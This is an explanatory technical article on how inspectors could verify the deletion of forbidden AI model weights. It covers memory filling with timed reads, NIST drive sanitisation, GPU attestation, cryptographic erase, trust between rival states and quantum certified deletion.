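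samdorey scaled the test results up to a compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, in which each tray is a server with its own CPUs, GPUs and drives. The total came to 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes, for everything except the drives. This is an extrapolation, and the GB200's CPUs are a different design from the AMD processor on which Amodo measured the hash rate. samdorey's own conclusion is more cautious and speaks only of tens of minutes.

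### How safe the time limit is

The margin between 40,900 and 65,536 is small. An owner with a processor 1.6 times as fast at this one calculation could discard labels and recompute them in time, and a state trying to keep a forbidden model might well be able to build such a processor.

The inspectors can widen the margin by shortening the time limit. samdorey regards 1 ms as a safe overestimate, since looking up data in memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and data-centre switches add only microseconds. With a limit of 0.1 ms, the cheat would need a processor 16 times as fast as Amodo's. Flash drives typically take tens of microseconds or more to respond, so their limit can't be shortened as much.

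A limit of 1 ms also has a more serious weakness. At 150 metres per microsecond, a helper up to 150 km away could in theory supply the answer. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which reduces the radius to around 100 km. The owner could keep the filler in another building or city and leave the weights in place. A 1 ms limit protects only against recomputing, so the inspectors also have to cut every connection out of the boundary.

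Bursuc and colleagues' proof doesn't strictly apply to the hash function for the CPU. The proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, so that the only way to learn an output is to compute it. samdorey says that the AES-based function meets this requirement, though it is not a cryptographic hash. But it is a pseudo-random function, which is designed to look random to people who don't have its key, and the prover needs the key to compute the labels. It isn't obvious that having the key would help a prover cheat, but cryptographers would need to examine the function before inspectors relied on it.

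### Drives are the slow part

The 1 TB drive that took Amodo about 95 minutes to fill would have taken about four minutes at its advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second. Drives of this size usually set aside around 30 GB as a fast cache and reach their advertised speed only when writing to it. After about 12 GiB, the test drive slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, and it averaged 160 MiB per second over the whole terabyte. At that average speed, the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours to fill.

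Part of this may be due to the drive. samdorey expects newer drives to sustain higher speeds, and suggests writing to several in parallel. But the CPU may then become the bottleneck. By the rule of thumb above, filling 15 TB with labels takes about 120 trillion hash computations. Even if each of 32 threads reaches the measured rate, this would take about 25 hours, roughly as long as writing the data. If the CPU does limit the speed, samdorey plans to generate the drives' labels on the GPUs.

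For drives, sending random data therefore looks better than generating it. A 400 Gb/s link delivers 15 TB in five minutes, about 300 times as fast as Amodo's drive could write it. The network would hardly slow the wipe, and the owner couldn't recompute missing data however fast its processors were. Generating the filler saves time mainly on main memory and GPU memory, which can be written faster than a network link can deliver data.

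samdorey raises two other possibilities. One is to wipe only part of a system at a time and add up the results, which would have to be done without giving the prover anywhere to move its data. The other is to design data centres with the storage in separate racks. A compute tray would then hold little besides its working memory, and inspectors could wipe it in the 43 minutes.

### How many random reads an inspector needs

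samdorey has not yet published a calculation of how long the questions themselves take. The sampling formula from the previous section gives an estimate, which is not samdorey's. Suppose that the owner has filled a 500 TB rack with the inspectors' data but has kept an 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4, which takes up 1.05 TB. This is 0.21% of the rack, so 0.21% of the filler is missing. A random read finds a missing block with probability 0.0021, and the chance that t reads all miss is

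0.9979^t.

With about 3,300 reads, the inspectors would have a 99.9% chance of catching an owner who kept the weights, whether the weights were stored in one place or in small pieces across the rack. The 4-bit version is half the size, so the inspectors would need about 6,600 reads for the same chance.

The result holds only if the owner can't recompute or fetch the missing data within the time limit. Every read must also reach the storage that the inspectors think they are reading, which depends on the drive's own software.

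At one read per millisecond, 3,300 reads take a little over three seconds. The inspectors need longer to prepare, because they have to compute the correct answers. Dividing the memory into chunks shortens this work too, since they can skip every chunk they won't ask about. By the same rule of thumb, one chunk takes about 17 million hash computations, or 0.4 seconds at the CPU rate that Amodo measured, so 3,300 different chunks take about 23 minutes. The inspectors can do this while the rack is filling, or before they travel.

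### Storage that the filler doesn't reach

Perito and Tsudik's proof requires the verifier to know how much memory the device has, and a solid-state drive has more than the capacity on its label. The drive includes extra flash memory to replace cells that wear out. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can address 900 GB. The user's data may be anywhere in the full 1,024 GB.

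If the drives in a GB200 system had the same proportion of spare flash, 15 TB of usable storage would come with about 2 TB that the inspectors' filler could not reach. That is enough for nearly two 8-bit copies of Mistral Large 4.

Remnants can also end up there when nobody intends to cheat. Drives spread writing evenly over their cells so that none wears out early, a technique called wear levelling. When a user overwrites a file, the drive normally puts the new data in fresh cells and leaves the old data where it was until it needs the space. Filling the drive forces it to reuse most of its cells, but not necessarily the spare ones. Drives also replace damaged blocks with others, and the damaged blocks may still contain old data.

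Ordinary read and write commands can't reach any of this, but the owner can by changing the drive's internal software (its firmware) or by removing the flash chips and reading them in a laboratory.

### Clearing, purging and destroying

Organisations that sell or throw away used drives face the same problem of leftover data, and NIST's Special Publication 800-88 is a standard reference for handling it. NIST published the current version, Revision 2, on 26 September 2025, replacing one from 2014. The revision moved away from instructions for individual devices and, for most techniques, now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, specifications from the US National Security Agency, or another standard that the organisation has approved.

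Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". In the draft of Revision 2 released for comment in July 2025, they distinguish three methods by the effort each withstands. The table shows these methods with the flash drive techniques that Jetico, which sells wiping software, lists under IEEE 2883 in *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026).

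| Method | Technique for flash drives | Withstands | Drive usable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting all the storage that the user can address | Simple recovery tools | Yes |
| Purge | The drive's own sanitise command, which erases the flash blocks or destroys the encryption key | Laboratory recovery | Usually |
| Destroy | Breaking the drive into particles of about 2 mm, burning it or melting it | Laboratory recovery | No |

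Filling a drive with the inspectors' data counts as clearing, and doing it repeatedly would not help much. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting hard drives many times, up to 39 times in some schemes, because it adds very little protection. They recommend purging or destruction to anyone who needs more protection.

Purging reaches more of the drive than clearing because the drive's built-in sanitise commands bypass the layer that hides the spare flash from the user. Erasing the encryption key is the fastest way to purge a drive, but it proves something different from erasing the data itself (see the next section). Under the final guideline, organisations should purge instead of clearing where possible, Connolly reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco. They should also destroy drives with highly sensitive data if the drives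 are leaving the organisation.

Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. They also advise against shredding or pulverising drives for anything above the lowest security category, because each fragment holds more data as storage becomes denser. Connolly confirms that this advice is in the final version. Degaussing, which erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field, doesn't work on flash. It may wreck the drive's electronics and leave the data in place.

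### Checking that a drive is clean

NIST wrote its guideline for owners who want to keep their data away from outsiders. In an inspection, the owner itself may want to recover the data, so steps that are reasonable for an honest company may give a rival state no assurance that the data is gone.

The guideline separates verification, a check that the chosen technique ran to completion, from validation, the decision on whether the result is good enough. For a drive purged with software, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it enough to check the status the tool reports, any errors and the drive's health. They see no need to sample the contents unless the organisation requires it. The final version keeps this advice, according to BitRaser, another seller of erasure software.

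If inspectors accept a drive's report that it has been sanitised, they are trusting the owner's own equipment. Chandramouli and Hibbard recognise that even honest owners face a version of this problem, because they must trust the manufacturer to have implemented the sanitise commands properly and may find it difficult or impossible to know what a command really does. They recommend asking the manufacturer for details, including a list of any areas that the command doesn't reach and the results of any tests. But a manufacturer's statement describes the drive as it left the factory, and the owner may have changed the firmware since.

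Inspectors could combine the methods. They would first have the owner run the sanitise command, then fill the drive with their own random data and query it under a time limit. This would prove that the addressable part contains nothing else, so they would have to trust the drive only for the spare flash. They could reduce their reliance on that trust by taking apart a random sample of the sanitised drives and reading the chips directly. This might not reveal leftover weights, because many drives encrypt everything they store, and encrypted weights look the same as random data.

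Physically destroying a drive requires much less trust than erasing it. Inspectors can watch the drive go into the furnace and examine what comes out, without knowing how its firmware works or how much spare flash it had. They still have to check that it is the right drive, since the owner could move a serial-number label from one drive to another before they arrive.

### What a certificate records

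After sanitising a drive, an organisation normally fills in a certificate. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, a complete certificate lists the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the method, technique and tool used, including the tool's version. It also includes the name, position and signature of the person who checked the result, with the date and place. Connolly reports that Revision 2 adds the outcome of validation to the certificate.

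A certificate is a statement usually signed by an employee of the owner or of a contractor the owner pays. For an inspection, the inspectors would also have to watch the work and sign the certificate.

Even a truthful certificate covers only one drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if an organisation loses track of drives before they reach the sanitisation site, its records show only the ones it sanitised. They recommend recording each drive when it arrives in the organisation, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it reaches the sanitisation site. Inspectors could compare these records with purchase invoices and look for drives that came in and never went out. Inspectors would most like to know where any backups are, but that entry is optional.

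### What each option costs the owner

Filling the storage keeps the machines out of service longest. By Amodo's figures, a full rack of GB200 trays would be idle for at least a day, unless the trays' drives are much faster than the one tested. The owner keeps all the hardware but loses everything stored on it, including the operating system.

Purging is quicker and leaves the owner with working drives, although they may need some reconfiguration before use. But sanitise commands usually apply to a whole drive, and a drive in a data centre may hold several customers' data. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept that an organisation may sometimes want to sanitise only part of a drive and keep the rest. They prefer to avoid this because data can spill into other areas, for instance when the drive replaces a damaged block.

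Chandramouli and Hibbard regard destruction as possibly the simplest and cheapest method for drives that nobody will use again. If the drives would have been reused, the owner has to buy replacements and dispose of the waste. In an AI data centre, this is probably affordable, since the drives are worth much less than the GPUs.

Main memory, GPU memory and much of the memory in switches lose their contents when the power goes off. For a single inspection, the inspectors could therefore have the owner unplug the servers, remove and destroy the drives, and restart the machines with new drives and software that both sides have examined. The inspectors would also have to check or replace the small chips in the servers that keep their firmware when the power is off. Filling the memory would then test whether the restarted machines hold anything unexpected. With no old drives to fill, this should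 take less than an hour, based on Amodo's figures.

Before the inspectors destroy the drives, the owner will want to copy other data, such as customers' files and the models that the agreement allows, to another site. Confidentiality prevents the inspectors from simply reading these files to check for the forbidden weights. If they allow the transfer without any check, the owner could copy the forbidden weights too.

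## Attested hardware and destroyed keys

Filling a server's storage is slow partly because the inspectors trust nothing inside the server. If they trusted one chip in it, that chip could report that an approved program had cleared the memory, and the inspectors would not have to time thousands of replies. In remote attestation, the chip signs a report about its machine and a verifier elsewhere checks the signature. Cloud customers use remote attestation to confirm that a rented server is running the right software before they send it anything secret.

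### How a GPU attests to its state

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can do this in confidential-computing mode. The process has five steps.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private key into the GPU. Nvidia states that the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the rest of the server.
2. When the GPU starts, a program in read-only memory loads and authenticates the next piece of firmware. The GPU hashes the firmware, and this hash is called a measurement. It then mixes the measurement with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key.
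3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The GPU puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI models in protected hardware, follows this sequence on GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Because the attestation key depends on the firmware, a GPU with altered firmware derives a different key and can't sign as the approved version. Without the random number, the owner could replay a report that the GPU signed before someone changed its software.

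The verifier also has to know that the attestation key belongs to a real GPU. It relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the GPU's identity key, the authority that gives the GPUs their identities, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. A verifier that knows the root certificate in advance can follow the signatures from it down to the report.

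Nvidia publishes the approved values, which it calls golden measurements, in signed files. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, a verifier can either send the GPU's report to Nvidia's cloud service, which returns a signed result, or compare the report with the golden measurements locally. Another Nvidia service shows whether the certificate behind the golden measurements is still valid. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes an overall pass or fail, the random number, and details such as when certificates expire and whether Nvidia has revoked them. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* shows that attestation works the same way for a single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation.

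A GPU also needs a suitable CPU. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, uses Intel or AMD processors that can run a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. Before the virtual machine's operating system starts, a secure processor in the CPU hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the user's programs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after every check has passed.

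### What attestation covers on an AI server

A GPU's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. These records cover the GPU's setup but not the data a customer has loaded into its memory, so a GPU full of forbidden weights can pass the same check as an empty one.

To get proof of erasure, the inspectors would have to add a wiping program whose source code both sides had examined. The server would start this program under attestation, and the program would overwrite everything it could reach and return a signed result. The inspectors would then know that the server had run the program they examined.

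However, a program in a confidential virtual machine can access only the memory and drives that the server's management software has assigned to it. The owner could give it 100 GB and keep the weights elsewhere on the server. The program would therefore have to control the whole server, as Amodo's does, and even then it could access a drive only through the drive's own firmware.

Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. The owner could forward the inspectors' random number to an identical, empty GPU in another building and return that GPU's report. The paper proposes identifying individual GPUs by small differences in their memory timing and tying them to a place on the network. Inspectors in the room can more simply disconnect the server from everything except their own laptop before they send the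 number.

### PURE: a signed proof of erasure

A chip can attest to the contents of its memory if its designers plan for it. In *PURE*, De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2019) built such a system for low-cost embedded devices, the kind that Tsudik, a co-author, had worked on with Perito nine years earlier. In a talk about the work, *Obtaining Provably Secure Services from Formally Verified Remote Attestation*, Tsudik, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2019) put a typical device's memory at about 32 KB for programs and 2 to 16 KB for data.

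PURE extends VRASED, an attestation system in which the device and the verifier share a secret key. Only a small piece of trusted code on the device may read the key. An added circuit monitors seven processor signals and resets the device if other software tries to read the key or break into the trusted code partway through.

1. The verifier sends a random challenge and names the region of memory to erase.
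2. Ordinary software on the device fills the region with zeros.
3. The trusted code computes a keyed checksum of the challenge and whatever the region now contains.
4. The verifier computes the checksum that zeros would give and compares the two.

The software that writes the zeros need not be trustworthy, because the checksum will be wrong if the software skips any. In a toy example, the secret key is 42, the challenge is 15, and the checksum starts from their sum, 57. For each memory cell, it triples the running value, adds the cell's content and keeps the last two digits. Four cells of zeros give 71, 13, 39 and 17. If malware has left a 5 in the third cell, the values are 71, 13, 44 and 32, and the verifier rejects the reply because the correct value is 17.

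Zeros would be useless as filler in protocols that lack trusted hardware, since a cheating device could compute the right answer without storing them. PURE can use zeros because only the trusted code on the device has the key, and that code always reads the real memory. For the same reasons, the verifier doesn't have to send random filler, time the replies or block outside help.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved that anyone who could fake an erasure could also break VRASED. They checked the changes to the trusted parts by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. They tested PURE on an open-source version of a common microcontroller, running on a reconfigurable chip, where it needed 0.4% more hardware than VRASED alone. The device can also prove that it has installed new software and restarted, which shows that the software began from a clean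 state. Producing the combined proofs of update, erasure and reset took hundreds of milliseconds.

These figures come from devices with a few kilobytes of memory, but the larger obstacle for AI weights is the type of attacker. PURE protects against malware that controls all the ordinary software on a device. The owner of an AI data centre also controls the hardware and can take it to a laboratory. The shared key is also a problem for rival states, because whoever installed it could forge every reply. GPUs avoid that problem by signing with a private key that the verifier never has.

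### Locking weights to approved machines

Trusted hardware can also restrict who can read the weights. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions.

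The protected program on that machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key. The CPU, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produce attestation reports that tie the challenge to the program's measurement and to a transport key. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid, that the certificates have not been revoked, and that the evidence is fresh. It sends the decryption key only if everything matches, encrypted so that only this program can open it.

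Other companies offer similar schemes. Corvex (2026) announced a product in March that releases keys only after attestation. Preview documentation from Nvidia describes a broker that checks CPU and GPU evidence before it releases the secret needed to decrypt a model. The protection seems to slow models only slightly. Nvidia reports that its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal performance when running models in confidential mode, though this figure comes from its own benchmark.

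Passing the Weight Custody Manifest's public tests shows that the software follows its own rules, but not whether a real GPU would keep the key safe. The 91 tests, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, all use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program together in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key.

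OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies, and that two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files. If outsiders can repeat this, inspectors could build the program from source code they had read and check that its hash matches the one in the attestation report.

The scheme suits an expired licence. The developer tells the broker to stop releasing keys, and the encrypted files on the customer's drives become useless once every running copy has stopped. Until then, a program that has already received the key probably still has both the key and the readable weights in memory. Under an international agreement, the developer itself has to give up the model. It controls the broker and can keep its own copy of the key, so seeing the broker refuse requests would not assure its rivals that the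 model is gone.

### A terabyte copy becomes a 32-byte copy

Cryptographic erase makes data unreadable by destroying its encryption key. Modern encryption typically uses a key of 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need some 10^51 years to try them all, so without the key, the encrypted weights are as useless as random data.

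Unlike filling or shredding, destroying the key makes every copy encrypted under it unreadable at the same moment, wherever it is. That includes backups in another country, drives the owner has lost track of, and the spare flash that the inspectors' filler can't reach.

But the inspectors now have to establish that nobody has kept a copy of the 32-byte key. The table compares the size of an 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4 with that of the key that decrypts it. The last row uses the sampling formula to give the number of random reads needed on a 500 TB rack for a 99.9% chance of noticing the missing filler.

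| | Weights | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.05 TB | 32 bytes |
| Time to send at 10 Gb/s | 14 minutes | 26 nanoseconds |
| Copies that fit in 1 GiB of unerased memory | none | 33.5 million |
| Random reads needed | about 3,300 | about 108 trillion |

At one read per millisecond, 108 trillion reads would take more than 3,000 years. They would be pointless anyway, because the memory that the wiping program occupies has room for millions of keys. A person could also write the key on paper as 64 characters and carry it out. Encryption makes what the inspectors are looking for 33 billion times smaller, which helps a cheat far more than it helps the inspectors.

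### Keys that never leave the chip

Destroying a key is stronger evidence of erasure if no person or ordinary program ever had the key. Some security chips can generate a key internally and sign a statement that they did so and that their rules forbid exporting it. If such a chip made the key, and the weights never existed unencrypted outside protected hardware, then once the chip destroys the key, the owner could recover the weights only by having broken into the chip beforehand or by breaking the encryption.

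A chip with little internal storage often keeps its keys on an outside drive, encrypted under a master key that the manufacturer fused into the chip and that the chip can't overwrite. An owner who has saved a copy of the encrypted key file can restore it after the supposed deletion, and the chip will decrypt it again. The inspectors therefore need to know that the key existed only in storage that the chip can clear, or in memory that loses its contents without power. Otherwise the owner has to destroy the chip.

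A deleted key may still be recoverable if it was once sent from one machine to another. The sender encrypts the key, but the owner can record the message and, if the encryption method is an older one that is later broken, decrypt it years after an inspection. Corvex uses a key exchange method designed to withstand future quantum computers, on the grounds that weights may remain valuable for decades.

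The weights also have to be readable while the model runs. *CloakLM* describes them as readable in GPU memory in confidential mode, while Corvex and *C8s* describe that memory as encrypted. Inspectors should plan for *CloakLM*'s account, under which they would have to see the machines powered down as well as the key destroyed.

Training a model is harder to protect than running one. Nvidia's eight-GPU Blackwell servers encrypt the links between their GPUs, which is enough for running Mistral Large 4 but not for training a frontier model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) said that Nvidia might have to change its design to support efficient confidential computing across many servers. If the owner trained a model on ordinary servers and encrypted it afterwards, destroying the key does not erase any readable checkpoints saved before the encryption.

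Honest owners also have a reason to keep a spare key. If the only key is stored in one chip and that chip fails, a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is lost. A more robust arrangement would let the chip pass the key to other attested chips and keep a signed list of the recipients. Every chip on the list would have to destroy its copy, and the inspectors would have to trust the list.

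The inspectors could avoid relying on the chip's claim of deletion by holding part of the key themselves. The key can be the XOR of two random 256-bit strings, either of which alone reveals nothing about it. If the inspectors hold one string and the owner's chip holds the other, the inspectors can destroy theirs and be certain it is gone. But the chip has to combine the two whenever it unlocks the weights, so the inspectors still depend on it never having leaked the key.

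### Whom rivals would have to trust

All of this depends on trusting the chip and its maker. Nvidia says that attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. That is what a cloud customer needs to know, but inspectors from a rival state also have to decide whether to trust Nvidia.

Suppose an American company uses Nvidia GPUs to show Chinese inspectors that it has destroyed a key. Nvidia is subject to American law. If the US government persuaded or forced it to cooperate, Nvidia could certify a signing key that doesn't belong to any real GPU, and the government could use it to sign whatever report it liked. Nvidia could also approve firmware that reports a deletion without performing it. The Chinese inspectors would see valid signatures in both cases.

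If a Chinese company had to prove the same thing to American inspectors, they might be more willing to accept Nvidia's certificates. But they would have to worry more about the owner, which has the chips in its own building. Attackers with physical access have extracted signing keys from confidential-computing hardware. Help Net Security notes that inspectors can't tell from a valid signature whether the key behind it is still in the chip, and that OPAQUE itself points to research on such attacks. Corvex's co-founder Seth Demsey calls his company's protection "a certainty", which goes too far. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

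The rest of the checking process also depends on the makers. Intel describes two independent verifiers for a server that combines its CPUs with Nvidia GPUs, one run by Intel and the other by Nvidia. Inspectors could do the comparison on their own computer, but they would still be using Nvidia's certificates and golden measurements. They also can't easily add a root of their own. Nvidia builds separate security chips, called external roots of trust, into some of its equipment, and Nvidia (2025) states that it doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else for these chips.

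A matching firmware measurement has a similar limit. It shows that the GPU runs the version Nvidia approved, but only Nvidia knows what that version does unless outsiders can examine the code. Writing new firmware jointly wouldn't remove the dependence on Nvidia because, as Petrie and Aarne explain, AI accelerators with secure start-up run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

A state could insist on chips from its own manufacturers, but then its rival would face the same problem. O'Gara and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as concentrated in a few companies, including TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, mostly in countries allied with the United States.

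### Hardware that both sides could inspect

In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne propose security hardware that rivals could all trust, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A Guarantee Processor would monitor how an AI accelerator is used and check it against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure would protect the processor and accelerator from physical tampering. The design would be open source so that each side could look for backdoors. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approved them.

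FlexHEG is mainly for checking what accelerators compute, but the same hardware could check an erasure. Two states could agree on the wiping program, and neither could replace it alone. Petrie and Aarne also mention that Nvidia lets other companies' devices read high-bandwidth memory without going through the CPU, so an inspector might use a jointly trusted card in a spare slot to read a GPU's memory and confirm what it contains. They warn that a sophisticated owner might fake these reads, and that confidential mode currently blocks them.

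How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure strong enough if no one can tamper with many devices unnoticed. Promises about future use need a stronger enclosure, one that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get the keys. A chip that holds the only key to a set of weights also needs the stronger enclosure, because by the time inspectors found broken seals, the owner could have recovered the key and the weights.

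The main drawback is the time needed to replace existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all the leading accelerators. Based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one in frontier AI work. If the makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would be complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker could separate those parts from the accelerator more easily. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which other companies might be able to do without the accelerator maker's help.

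### Designs without a shared chip

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) doubt that rivals can come to trust the same chip. They cite a survey in which Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An attacker might hide a malicious circuit in a design block bought from another company, alter the silicon at a level very hard to inspect, or swap one chip for another inside the package, and nobody could patch the flaw once the chip was in use.

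Cankaya and colleagues' own design, which records fingerprints of a data centre's traffic, contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Where one side has to rely on the other's equipment, a passive optical splitter sends it a copy of the light signal, so it can check the result with its own computer. Both sides then need to trust only the splitter, which is a simple piece of glass. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They think transparent chips such as FlexHEG could add further protection, but the design would not depend on them.

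Filling the memory with random data already works without a signature from Nvidia or anyone else. Inspectors have no equivalent way to check a cryptographic erase. The owner's chip must be able to use the key, and the inspectors can't see inside the chip. They can't fill every place where 32 bytes might be hidden, and an ordinary key is a string of bits, so copying it leaves no trace. Without a chip they trust, the inspectors have to take the owner's word that the key is gone.

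## Certified deletion with quantum states

Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading one usually changes it. Cryptographers have used this to design encryption that lets a recipient either read a message or prove that they have given up the chance to read it, but not both. In an early scheme by Unruh (2014), the recipient sends the whole quantum message back. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, replaced the return with a certificate, an ordinary string of bits that the recipient obtains by destroying the quantum message. They compare deletion to handing back a locked safe without ever having had the key, after which the recipient can't get at the contents even if they later obtain the key.

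### Two ways to write a bit

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit and can be a single photon. A sender can write a 0 or a 1 into a qubit in either of two ways, called bases. If the sender uses the photon's polarisation, one basis consists of the horizontal and vertical directions, and the other of the two diagonals.

Reading the qubit in the basis the sender used gives the right value, but reading it in the other basis gives 0 or 1 with equal probability and replaces the original value with that random result. Physicists call the two bases computational and Hadamard. Certified deletion puts the message in one and uses the other to check the deletion, so "message basis" and "deletion basis" are clearer names.

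The recipient can't get around this by copying the qubit first. A machine that correctly copies both values of the message basis would turn a qubit written in the deletion basis into two entangled qubits instead of two copies, and either of them would give a random result when read in the deletion basis. By the no-cloning theorem, no machine can copy every unknown state. The sender can still prepare the same qubits as often as it likes because it knows what it wrote.

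### An example with eight qubits

The sender, who is the verifier here, wants to encrypt a single bit, a 1, so that the recipient can later prove its deletion.

1. The sender picks four of the eight qubits at random to carry a mask for the message and uses the other four as checks. It writes a random bit into every qubit, in the message basis for the mask and in the deletion basis for the checks.
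2. It combines the four mask bits into one with a hash function. The hash function in this example is XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The mask bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the result is 1.
3. It combines the message with this result and with one more random bit, here a 1, again by XOR. The masked message is 1.
4. It sends the recipient the eight qubits and the masked message. It keeps the list of bases, the check bits and the extra random bit as the secret key.

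To decrypt, the recipient needs the key. It measures the four mask qubits in the message basis, computes the XOR of the results and removes the mask. To delete, it measures all eight qubits in the deletion basis and sends the results to the sender as its certificate. The sender compares the results at the four check positions with its own record and ignores the rest. In the table, an asterisk marks a random result.

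| Qubit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | mask | check | check | mask | check | mask | mask | check |
| Sender's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient deletes | 0* | 0 | 1 | 0* | 1 | 1* | 0* | 0 |
| Recipient reads | 1 | 1* | 1* | 0 | 0* | 1 | 1 | 0* |

In the deletion row, the checks come out as 0, 1, 1 and 0, as the sender expects. The recipient has replaced the mask bits with random bits, so it can no longer remove the mask, even with the key.

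In the full scheme, unlike in the example, the sender draws the hash function at random from a family of functions and can encrypt messages of any length. The sender also adds error-correction data, since real equipment misreads some qubits, and accepts a certificate in which a small share of the check bits are wrong.

### Reading first and deleting afterwards

A dishonest recipient may try to read the message bits, keep them, and then produce a certificate. It doesn't know which qubits carry the mask, but it can read all eight in the message basis and use the key, once it arrives, to pick out the results that matter. This destroys the check bits. Whatever it then puts in the certificate, each check is right with probability 1/2, so it passes all four with probability 1/16. With k checks, the probability is 2^(−k), which is about 3 in 10^39 for 128 checks.

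Reading fewer qubits in the message basis doesn't help. If the recipient reads seven in the message basis and one in the deletion basis, it has the complete mask only if that one is a check, which happens half the time. It must then get the other three checks right by luck, so its overall chance is again 1/16. If it reads two in the deletion basis, its chance falls to about 1 in 19. A partial mask is useless in this example, because the XOR of four bits is still random to someone who knows three of them.

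The recipient could also measure several qubits jointly, or link them to other qubits and measure those later. Broadbent and Islam's proof covers every such strategy and puts no limit on the recipient's computing power. It relies on an uncertainty relation, a law of quantum mechanics that limits how much anyone can know about both bases at once. The recipient's uncertainty about the mask bits, plus the uncertainty its certificate leaves about the same qubits in the deletion basis, must total at least one bit per mask qubit. Because the checks are in random places, a certificate that gets nearly all of them right would almost certainly have been nearly right about the mask qubits too, had the sender used those as checks. The second uncertainty is therefore small, so the recipient must know almost nothing about the mask.

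### What the scheme promises

Cryptographers state such a promise as a game between a challenger, who plays the sender, and an adversary, who plays a dishonest recipient.

1. The adversary names a message.
2. The challenger secretly tosses a coin, encrypts either this message or a string of zeros, and hands over the result.
3. The adversary returns a certificate.
4. The challenger reveals the whole key, and the adversary guesses which of the two it received.

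The scheme is secure if the probability that the certificate passes and the adversary also guesses "the message" is practically the same whichever way the coin fell. Broadbent and Islam warn against looking only at the games in which the certificate passes. The eight-qubit example shows why, since a recipient who reads everything first passes one time in 16 and then knows the message for certain. The scheme protects the message by making such cases extremely rare.

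The order of the last two steps is essential, because a recipient who already had the key would know which qubits were the checks. It could read qubits 1, 4, 6 and 7 in the message basis and the others in the deletion basis, fill the gaps in the certificate with invented bits, and pass every time while keeping the message. Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues (2021) call this attack unavoidable in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited*. Certified deletion therefore shows only that a recipient who hasn't already read the message will never be able to read it.

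### Reusable keys

Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs a new key for every message. The key must be at least as long as the message, so a sender would need more than 1.05 TB of secret key to encrypt an 8-bit copy of Mistral Large 4. Hiroka and colleagues remark that a user with enough storage for all these keys could have stored the data instead.

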